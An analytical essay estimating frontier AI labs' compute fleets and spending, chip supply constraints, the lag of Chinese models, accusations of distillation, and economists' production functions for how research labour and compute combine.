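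Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $3.58 billion a year at the end of 2024, which paid for about 209,000 H100-equivalents at $1.95 per H100-equivalent hour. Press reports put OpenAI's cloud spending at $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending rate at the end of 2025 and calculated that it paid for 1.64 million H100-equivalents, within 6 percent of the estimate from power. The agreement is reassuring because the power method relies on assumptions about the mix of chips, while the spending method relies on assumptions about prices. But it may be partly luck, since the spending estimate ranges from 1.14 to 2.41 million, and the same method's figure for the end of 2024 was about a third higher than the power method's.

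### Weaker estimates for the other labs

Anthropic's figure starts from an OpenAI memo telling investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI had an interest in making a competitor look small. About half of Anthropic's power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less work per megawatt than Nvidia's newest chips. The estimate is therefore 1,377 MW × 865, or 1.19 million.

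The spending figures fit this less well. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42 percent of OpenAI's bill, although the memo implies it had about three-quarters as much power as OpenAI. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, or paid less for them. The data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents by then, so a total above one million for Anthropic is plausible.

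Google DeepMind's compute is hard to estimate because it has to be separated from the rest of Google's. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which Epoch AI assumes 69 percent were running. Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's machine learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which rents chips to outsiders but also runs Google's Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half, or 46 percent overall. The compute used by Meta's lab is hard to estimate for the same reason, because Meta also uses its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see.

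These estimates are also a year old, and Anthropic has grown quickly since. Josh You (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That quarterly figure is equivalent to close to $40 billion a year. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year, and it expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. The gap between the two companies is probably much smaller than it was.

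### Shares of the world's chips, and how fast they grow

The estimates for the five labs add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. By its estimate, 16 million of these were running if chips take one quarter to install, and 12 million if they take two. OpenAI's share was therefore 10 to 15 percent, and the five labs together probably used less than half. Smaller developers, recommendation systems, image generators and scientific models used much of the rest.

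According to Epoch AI's summary page *AI chips*, 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent went to China, including the chips China makes itself.

| What is growing | Approximate growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute in the chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| World stock of AI compute, in 2025 | 3-fold |
| Largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold |
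| OpenAI's compute, in 2024 and 2025 | 4-fold |
| Compute used in the largest language model training runs, since 2020 | 5-fold |

In October 2026 Epoch AI found that additions to the world's AI capacity were doubling every nine months, after growing about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is weak, and Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin, its next generation of chips.

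The compute used by training runs and leading labs has been growing faster than the supply of chips, which can continue for a while as they take a larger share. If OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20 percent of the world's compute and quadrupled it every year while the world's stock tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and pass 80 percent in five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold annual growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

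Until then, a lab with enough money can get more compute during a global shortage by outbidding other users, so the shortage first affects labs without that money.

### How a lab divides its compute

A lab uses compute for experiments, final training of the models it releases, and serving users. Denain and Wu found that final training takes a small part of the total. If chips worked at a third of their peak 8-bit speed, a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025 could do all the arithmetic for training Grok 4 in about five days.

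OpenAI's final training runs accounted for about 7 percent of its cloud spending in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that research and inference took roughly equal shares in 2025.

| OpenAI's compute spending | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $5 billion | about $8 billion |
| Serving users | about $1.8 billion | about $8 billion |
| Total | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion |

By these figures, spending on research compute rose by about 60 percent in a year, while spending on compute to serve users more than quadrupled. A lab's total compute can therefore grow much faster than the compute it uses to improve its next model.

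Anthropic has kept a larger share for research and development, which took about 60 percent of its compute spending in 2025. Its filing for a stock market listing shows that most of the $8.9 billion it spent on compute in the first half of 2026 also went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

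Anthropic has also begun to publish how it divides its research and development compute. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for leading labs to coordinate on slowing development, and days later the company released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work used about 6 percent of research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, and research driven by AI systems used about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic chose to track compute partly because it considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

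These are a company's own figures for a single week, and the categories are hard to define. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs log every job and let outside auditors check the totals, but concede that they cannot crisply define research that makes models more capable. A researcher's coding assistant runs on inference, just as a customer's does, but its purpose is research. A lab may also train on a customer's conversation after serving it, so the same computing supports both the product and the next model. Some chips are always idle because they are spares, broken or newly delivered.

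### Who owns the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. They depend on cloud companies, which finance the data centres and rent them the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024.

Some of these suppliers also compete with their customers. Google rents chips to Anthropic while its own lab, DeepMind, builds rival models. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than twice what Anthropic spent on cloud compute in 2025. A supplier with its own lab can decide whether its next chips go to that lab or to a customer, and what to charge.

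Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners", so the suppliers' power does not come from votes. Amazon had invested about $8 billion by the end of 2025, a stake worth roughly $74 billion on paper in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon's influence comes from its commercial relationship with Anthropic, which has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade.

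That commitment is a small part of the total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, about eleven times Anthropic's annualised revenue. Nearly all of it is for computing, and $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030. The contracts secure chips that rivals would otherwise buy, but Anthropic will still owe very large sums if its sales disappoint.

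The suppliers are at financial risk too. Epoch AI's figures suggest that Anthropic used more than half of all Amazon's Trainium2 capacity at the end of 2025, and Amazon would struggle to replace such a customer quickly. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The company has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, has guaranteed $29 billion of it. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could be liable for much of that $29 billion.

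Anthropic is also trying to depend less on its suppliers. It spreads its orders across several cloud companies and chip designs, and Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company plans to set up its own data centres. Even with its own data centres, it would still depend on the companies that make the chips.

### From chip design to a powered data centre

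A chip passes through several concentrated industries before a lab can use it. Nvidia designs most AI chips, while Google, working with Broadcom, designs its own, called TPUs. TSMC manufactures most AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory that each chip needs to hold a model's weights close to the processor. A data centre operator then installs the chips and connects them to enough electricity.

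Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Because the newer chips are more powerful, the total compute shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is more than OpenAI's entire fleet provided nine months earlier.

Memory matters most when a model is serving users. The model has to read its weights from memory for each token it writes, so memory often limits its speed. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity for running AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents count only arithmetic, so they understate how much more the newest chips can do for users. Memory was scarce well before this year's growth. SK Hynix announced in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire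 output for 2026.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) puts the power draw of all AI chips sold by then at more than 10 GW, not counting the servers around them and the cooling. Supplying that much electricity takes generation on the scale of power stations.

The shortage shows most clearly in the price of chips that are ready to use. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30 percent between the start of 2026 and May. Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill of $9.9 billion included $5 billion of short-term commitments, which cost considerably more than the same compute under multi-year contracts (TMTPost, 2026, *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*, "Anthropic's third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure reached $9.9 billion, 58 percent of revenue"). *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports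 that the company returned to an operating loss that quarter.

It is harder to tell which earlier link causes the shortage. At CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, installing delivered chips took about three months in May 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year. If buildings or electricity were the main limit, that wait would have grown. The shorter wait suggests that chips and their memory were scarcer than places to put them, at least for one company.

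In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Lauricella mentions growing local opposition to data centres and reports that less new capacity will open over the next year than expected. Rolfes adds that capacity a lab has contracted may still lack power or permits. The main constraint in late 2026 is therefore probably finished capacity, meaning chips already installed and powered. Chip and memory output seems to have been the main cause of the shortage so far, but power and permits may be becoming more important.

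### Why spending does not identify the scarce input

An input can be expensive without being scarce, and spending totals can support opposite conclusions depending on which spending one counts. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on compute in 2025, which suggests that compute matters most. But compute accounted for only about $8 billion of its $19 billion in research and development expenses that year. Staff, data and other costs made up more than half, so research spending alone would suggest that compute is not the main resource.

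A company that pays a premium for chips this quarter, when it could get them more cheaply under a long contract, must expect to lose a lot by waiting. Anthropic's short-term commitments are therefore stronger evidence that compute is scarce than the hundreds of billions of dollars it has promised to spend over the long term. The long-term commitments reflect its managers' forecasts of what it will need, which could be too high or too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that even commitments of about $800 billion will not be enough.

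Even the premium doesn't show what the extra chips were for. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* includes a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) found in April that nearly $700 billion of yearly capital spending would still not meet demand. A lab with more customers than it can serve will pay a great deal for another chip even if its researchers already have enough. It could also move compute from research to serving those customers, which would slow its research. Anthropic's published figures don't show which of these happened.

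## Comparisons of labs that are rich in one resource and poor in another

Some labs have had plenty of one resource and little of another, so their results are a rough test of how much each resource matters. If a lab with little data takes the lead, then leading doesn't require owning a lot of data. If the lab with the largest training runs falls behind, then large training runs aren't enough. Such comparisons can rule out simple claims, but they can't measure how much each resource contributes, because there are few labs, they differ in many ways at once, and success itself brings resources. A lab with a good model attracts investors, their money pays for chips, and the chips attract researchers.

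The Epoch Capabilities Index puts the labs' models on one scale by combining their scores on many tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), explains the method. The index estimates how difficult each test is, meaning the capability at which a model would score 50 percent, and how sharply scores on it rise with capability. It then gives each model the capability that best fits all its scores. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. The frontier rises by an average of 14 points a year, so a gap of 7 points equals about six months.

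### Meta and Google: plenty of user data

When The Economist compared data to oil in 2017, its examples included Google's parent company and Facebook, now Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic had no search engine or social network, and no product with many users before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. OpenAI still took the lead with GPT-4 in 2023, and Anthropic later joined it among the leading labs.

Google has since caught up more than once. Its Gemini 2.5 Pro set a new record on the index in March 2025, and in November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, about 4 points above the model OpenAI had released five days earlier. Google was also rich in chips and researchers, and its staff had invented the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, so its recovery isn't evidence that its user data mattered. Google had plenty of all three resources in 2022, so OpenAI's early lead probably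 came partly from its managers' choices about what to build and when to release it.

Meta is a better test because its fortunes changed while its user data stayed much the same. Epoch AI notes that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, championed openly released models in July 2024, and that the company later reportedly discussed abandoning the largest of them, Llama 4 Behemoth, in favour of a closed one. Meta then went on a hiring spree and built up about a million H100-equivalents for its lab. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scored 155, less than 3 points below the best model then on general sale.

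These cases refute the simple claim that whoever holds the most data wins. Data may still matter, because user data was probably the wrong kind. Private messages and social media posts are mostly poorer training text than the public web, and using them would breach users' privacy. If Meta and Google held back for privacy reasons, nobody has yet fully tested their private data in a frontier model.

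Chatbot conversations are closer to what a lab needs, and OpenAI had a head start in collecting them. But on scaling01's trend lines, Anthropic's index scores were rising by 18 points a year in July 2026 and OpenAI's by 14, even without counting Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. If the conversations had created a strong feedback loop, OpenAI should have pulled away from Anthropic.

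### SpaceXAI: the largest training runs

SpaceXAI put far more compute into single training runs than its competitors did in 2025. Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute alongside index scores. Epoch is confident about its estimates for DeepSeek but calls its estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
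| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | 139 |
| Grok 3 | SpaceXAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated | DeepSeek | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 137 |
| Grok 4 | SpaceXAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
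| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145 |

DeepSeek-V3 is a fairer comparison for Grok 3 than R1 is, because R1 is a reasoning model and the version of Grok 3 in the table is not. Grok 3 took about a hundred times as much compute as V3 and scored 2 points more, which is within the margin of error. Grok 4 did better and was about level with o3, the reasoning model OpenAI had released in April, but GPT-5 passed Grok 4 a month later with roughly an eighth of the compute.

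Epoch AI considers both Grok models probably inefficient for their size. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Catch-up algorithmic progress* wrote that people widely see Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B as models whose developers used large amounts of compute to make up for weak algorithms. On that view, talent was scarcer than compute at xAI and Meta.

SpaceXAI ran the largest final training runs but did not win, and its lack of total compute may be another reason. At the end of 2025 it had the smallest stock of chips among the five large developers, about a third of OpenAI's. A lab that uses much of its compute on one run has less left for the experiments that would show how to make the run efficient. SpaceXAI's record is therefore evidence against the claim that the lab with the largest training run wins, but we can infer little from it about whether the lab with the most total compute wins.

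In 2026 SpaceXAI rented out its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, giving up chips equal to about half its total at the end of 2025. It evidently valued the rent more than the use of those chips in its own research. Compute was therefore probably not SpaceXAI's main constraint, whereas Anthropic was paying high prices for all the compute it could get. SpaceXAI is still competing, however, and according to scaling01 it is one of several American labs working on models with about 10 trillion parameters.

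### Chinese labs: little compute, a lag of months

DeepSeek's R1 was the strongest early evidence that compute matters less than people had thought. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and guesses that training OpenAI's o1, which came out in full a month earlier, took 4 × 10^25. The guess assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and added little compute in post-training. R1 scored about 3 points below o1 on the index, so DeepSeek came close with perhaps a tenth of the training compute.

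Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

Estimates of how far the Chinese models are behind differ widely, especially for Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the latest American models in a test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had put an earlier Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, about eight months behind, based on nine benchmarks, two of which model developers could not have seen.

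| What the estimate compares | Models | Estimated lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models on Epoch's index | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models on Epoch's index | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models on CAISI's tests | DeepSeek V4 | about 8 months | CAISI |
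| Chinese and American models on the Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | scaling01 |
| Chinese and American models on Epoch's index, preliminary score | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| Open-weight and closed models on cybersecurity tests | GLM-5.3 (October 2026) | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

Open-weight models are those whose weights anyone can download. The best of them are mostly Chinese, so the two comparisons overlap.

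The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement over K3. Agent tasks and short coding problems, where K3 is strongest, make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. But K3 scored only about 39 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. British and American government testers also found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cybersecurity tasks, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A lag of about five months therefore describes K3's general ability better than a lag of weeks.

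A small percentage gap can also represent a long delay. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. K3's preliminary score of 155.5 on Epoch's index is also 3 percent below the 160 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was released five weeks earlier.

These figures measure how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now. Looking forward, scaling01 estimates that Chinese labs will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, launched in April 2026, at the end of that year, nearly nine months later. The forward figure is longer because progress at the frontier has been speeding up. The 8-point gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026 amounted to four months of progress, but at the earlier pace of 14 points a year it would have been about seven. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz estimates that K3 is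 at least four months behind and most likely six.

Ahmed (2026) reported in late November, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that China's lag could reach nine months as its labs contend with export controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation. China has consistently trailed since 2023, and no Chinese model has yet led the general index.

### How a shortage of chips has shaped Chinese models

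Chinese labs have responded to the shortage by designing models that need less arithmetic. Many use a mixture of experts, in which the model activates only a small part of its weights for each token. Meituan, a Chinese meal-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates the compute with the usual formula, counting only the active weights:

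6 × 48 billion active parameters × 35 trillion tokens ≈ 10^25 FLOP

Using all of LongCat's 1.6 trillion parameters for every token would have taken about 33 times as much compute. Cunningham estimates that Kimi K3, which activates 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, needed a little over twice LongCat's compute if it trained on the same amount of text. That is about a twentieth of Grok 4's compute, although K3 scored 8 points higher a year later. Better algorithms throughout the industry account for part of that difference.

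Meituan's chips also had less memory than the 80 gigabytes of an Nvidia H800, and the company says memory became the main bottleneck. To work around this, it split the training work across the cluster in six different ways and stored recurring patterns of text in a large lookup table, so that the chips had less to calculate. Cunningham estimates that the final run took about 33 days. LongCat performs well below the frontier. Meituan is the sort of company whose data Kai-Fu Lee expected to carry China ahead, but it was short of good chips, so its result can't show how much the data helped.

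Chinese chips are a better substitute for Nvidia's in answering users than in training frontier models. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 chip does the work of three to five Huawei Ascend chips in answering users, but eight to ten in frontier training, where thousands of chips must constantly exchange updates. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DT chips would need about 49 days for a training run the size of K3's, while 50,000 GB300s could in theory finish in about five. A lab with slower chips can also run fewer experiments.

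The shortage has slowed Chinese labs and made them use compute more efficiently, without keeping them out of the field. It isn't the only reason for their efficiency, since American labs also gain from cheaper models. But a lab with ample chips has less reason to risk a training run on an untried method for saving compute, as Epoch AI notes.

### What the labs' leaders say is holding them back

The fullest account from a Chinese lab is a leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. DeepSeek has not confirmed it. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) describes the remarks as widely attributed to Liang and reports that the company suspended its next funding round days after they spread.

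Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026) interprets the transcript to mean that compute is the one thing keeping China's best labs from catching up. The excerpts in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* are more mixed. Asked about post-training, Liang says the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic is mainly in high-quality data annotation, the work of producing and labelling examples for a model to learn from. He says half the company, including its most important researchers, is now labelling data, and he expects China to handle the problem fairly well within a year. The two accounts are compatible, because compute can be the main limit on the whole effort while expert-made data is the main limit on post-training.

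Liang is less consistent about why the data is scarce. In one answer he says DeepSeek can't afford as much high-end annotation as American labs. In another he says money has little to do with it and the bottleneck is time. He thinks the talent shortage is temporary because people learn quickly when an industry needs them, and he compares it with the early shortage of people who could build websites. He was speaking to investors, who would prefer shortages that their money or a short wait can fix.

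He also said Huawei had allocated DeepSeek about 16,000 accelerators, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent chips. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* adds that he thought other Chinese companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". The Huawei allocation would equal roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, compared with OpenAI's 1.74 million at the end of 2025. DeepSeek's first outside funding round raised 50 billion yuan, about $7 billion, less than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

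Tang Jie, who leads Z.ai, has been blunter than Liang about the result. Epoch AI quotes him as saying that the gap between Chinese and American AI may be widening.

### Can a lab make up for a tenth of the compute?

An April 2026 essay from Epoch AI considers three ways a compute-poor lab, one with roughly a tenth or less of the leaders' compute, could keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each helps close the gap only if it benefits the poorer lab more than the leaders. For example, a new method that doubles what every lab gets from a chip leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

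A shortage of compute pushes labs to find more efficient methods, and DeepSeek has produced well-known ones. Epoch AI still expects richer labs to innovate at least as fast as poorer ones, because testing ideas takes compute, some methods work better at larger scale, and rich labs can pay for the best researchers. It notes that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

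That history is weaker evidence than it looks, because those companies were also rich in talent and Epoch AI concedes that the ideas may not have needed much compute. Liang says exploratory research needs few chips. In the table of 2025 models, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking scored 5 points higher than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, though the two used nearly equal compute and came out within two weeks of each other. OpenAI gave gpt-oss away and had little reason to make it rival its paid models, and Qwen may have learned from other labs' outputs. Even so, the comparison gives no sign that OpenAI was getting more from each unit of compute. Epoch AI's claim would be sounder if it said only that a compute-poor lab is unlikely to out-invent its rivals by a factor of ten.

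Labs can copy the leaders' methods when researchers change jobs, talk to one another or work backwards from public hints. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a rival called RoseTTAFold within seven months. RoseTTAFold may have used about half as much compute, but it scored 80 percent on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2.

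Epoch AI gives several reasons why copying isn't enough. A lab that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a new model, while the rival kept advancing. Economists have estimated that a company's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent when similar firms raise their research spending by 10 percent, an effect far too small to offset a tenfold gap. Leading labs can also copy their rivals, and Chinese models are especially easy to study because many are open.

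Copying the leading lab makes it easier to find out what works, but it can only happen after the leader has released something. It can therefore help a lab stay within months of the leader more easily than it can help it catch up. Even with copying, MiniMax and Z.ai have spent most of their research compute on experiments.

**Training on the leaders' outputs.** Distillation is the only method that clearly favours the follower, but Epoch AI estimates that the saving is several-fold, short of tenfold. Part of the evidence is that Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many tokens, though distillation was only part of its recipe. In addition, people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time.

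Heavy distillation would produce uneven results like K3's. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason for the model's weakness at cybersecurity. Mowshowitz thinks distillation is part of the explanation for K3, but far from all of it.

### The accusations of distillation

Some of the evidence on how much distillation has helped Chinese labs is held only by their American rivals. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says the labs bought access through resellers. The third column below assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Epoch AI takes from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert.

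| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens | What Anthropic says it sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, grading of answers, ways to avoid politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34 billion | Coding, tool use, control of a computer |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses and other technical records, some of which matched named researchers or senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Outsiders can't inspect the records, and Anthropic competes with these labs and favours export controls. But the accusation is specific, and OpenAI made a similar one to a US House committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had got round its access restrictions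 to collect model outputs, according to Just Security.

On these numbers, distillation from Claude can't account for DeepSeek's abilities, because its 1.5 billion tokens are fewer than the 4 billion that Epoch AI considers enough to distil R1. Using Claude to grade answers could help more than the volume suggests, because DeepSeek's model would learn from its own attempts. MiniMax's figures are large enough to matter a good deal.

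The dispute sharpened after Kimi K3 appeared. Michael Kratsios, a Trump administration technology official, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Other researchers pointed to a lack of evidence and credited Moonshot's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Fable 5 had been out for only 37 days when Moonshot announced K3, so any distillation probably shaped the last stages of post-training and not the 2.8-trillion-parameter base model. By mid-September US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, although analysts said this was not the only explanation for their progress (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). At the end of that month, OpenAI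 also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

Anthropic argues that the distillation campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chips, because Chinese progress depends on American models and large-scale distillation itself needs advanced chips. The claim about dependence on American models fits the evidence for some labs. The claim about chips is doubtful for simple distillation, because one training pass over 130 billion tokens would take a model the size of K3 about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1 percent of its estimated pre-training compute. It is more plausible for reinforcement learning, where a lab uses the stronger model to write tasks and then has to run its own model on them many times.

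### What remains of the gap

A rough calculation can check whether Epoch AI's conclusion fits the measured lag. Suppose that training compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI finds, and that better algorithms make each unit of compute count for 2.8 times as much each year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues assume. Effective compute then grows 14-fold a year, and the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present level is

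lag in years = ln(compute gap) ÷ ln(14)

A tenfold gap in effective training compute gives a lag of about ten months. If distillation recovers a factor of three, the remaining 3.3-fold gap gives a lag of about five and a half months. Most general estimates of the lag for Chinese models are between four and eight months, and that range is consistent with a follower that recovers part of a tenfold disadvantage. The calculation assumes that the index depends only on effective training compute, and a different rate of algorithmic progress would change the result.

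Epoch AI doubts that the gap will narrow much in the next two or three years, because American companies are building data centres faster while export controls and weak domestic chip production hold China back. It is much less certain about later years, because Chinese labs may smuggle or rent chips and China may learn to make better ones. AI systems that do AI research could also widen the lead even if the ratio of chips stayed the same, because the lab with more compute could run more of them.

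## Estimates of how research labour and compute combine

Labs differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to show how many extra researchers would make up for missing chips. Economists instead use a production function, a formula that calculates output from the amounts of inputs. For AI research, the output is software progress, meaning better methods that get more capability out of the same compute. The inputs are research labour, which comes from people and increasingly from AI systems, and experiment compute, which is used to test their ideas.

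### The research production function

The simplest version in use gives each input a fixed weight:

software progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives research labour a weight of 0.55 and compute a weight of 0.45. With these weights, a lab that quadruples its research labour without adding chips makes progress about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55). Quadrupling only the chips makes progress about 1.9 times as fast (4^0.45), and quadrupling both makes it 4 times as fast.

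This formula assumes that labour can always substitute for compute to some degree. If research instead needs the two in fixed proportions, quadrupling the number of researchers adds nothing once every chip is in use.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, covers both cases and everything in between:

progress = [0.45 × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.55 × labour^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This becomes the fixed-weight formula as σ approaches 1 and fixed proportions as σ approaches zero. Economists call the inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. The table starts from a lab with one unit of each input and shows how much faster the lab progresses with more labour and the same chips.

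| Elasticity (σ) | Four times the labour | A hundred times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 12.6 |
| 2.58 | 2.5 | 41 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour could not raise progress above 2.2 times its starting rate. With four times the labour, the three lower rows give similar results, so modest gains in researchers' productivity are weak evidence of which row is right. The difference matters a great deal, though, if AI systems come to supply a hundred times as much research labour as people do now.

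### What labs' own choices suggest

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. If compute is a good substitute for people, a firm will shift sharply towards compute when chips become cheaper relative to wages. If the two have to go together, the firm's mix will barely change. Their equation is

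ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

One estimate, based on 27 yearly observations, put the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) at 2.58. When wages rose by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a firm used about 2.6 percent more compute per employee. On this estimate, compute and labour are strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips would do little to stop a lab with enough good researchers.

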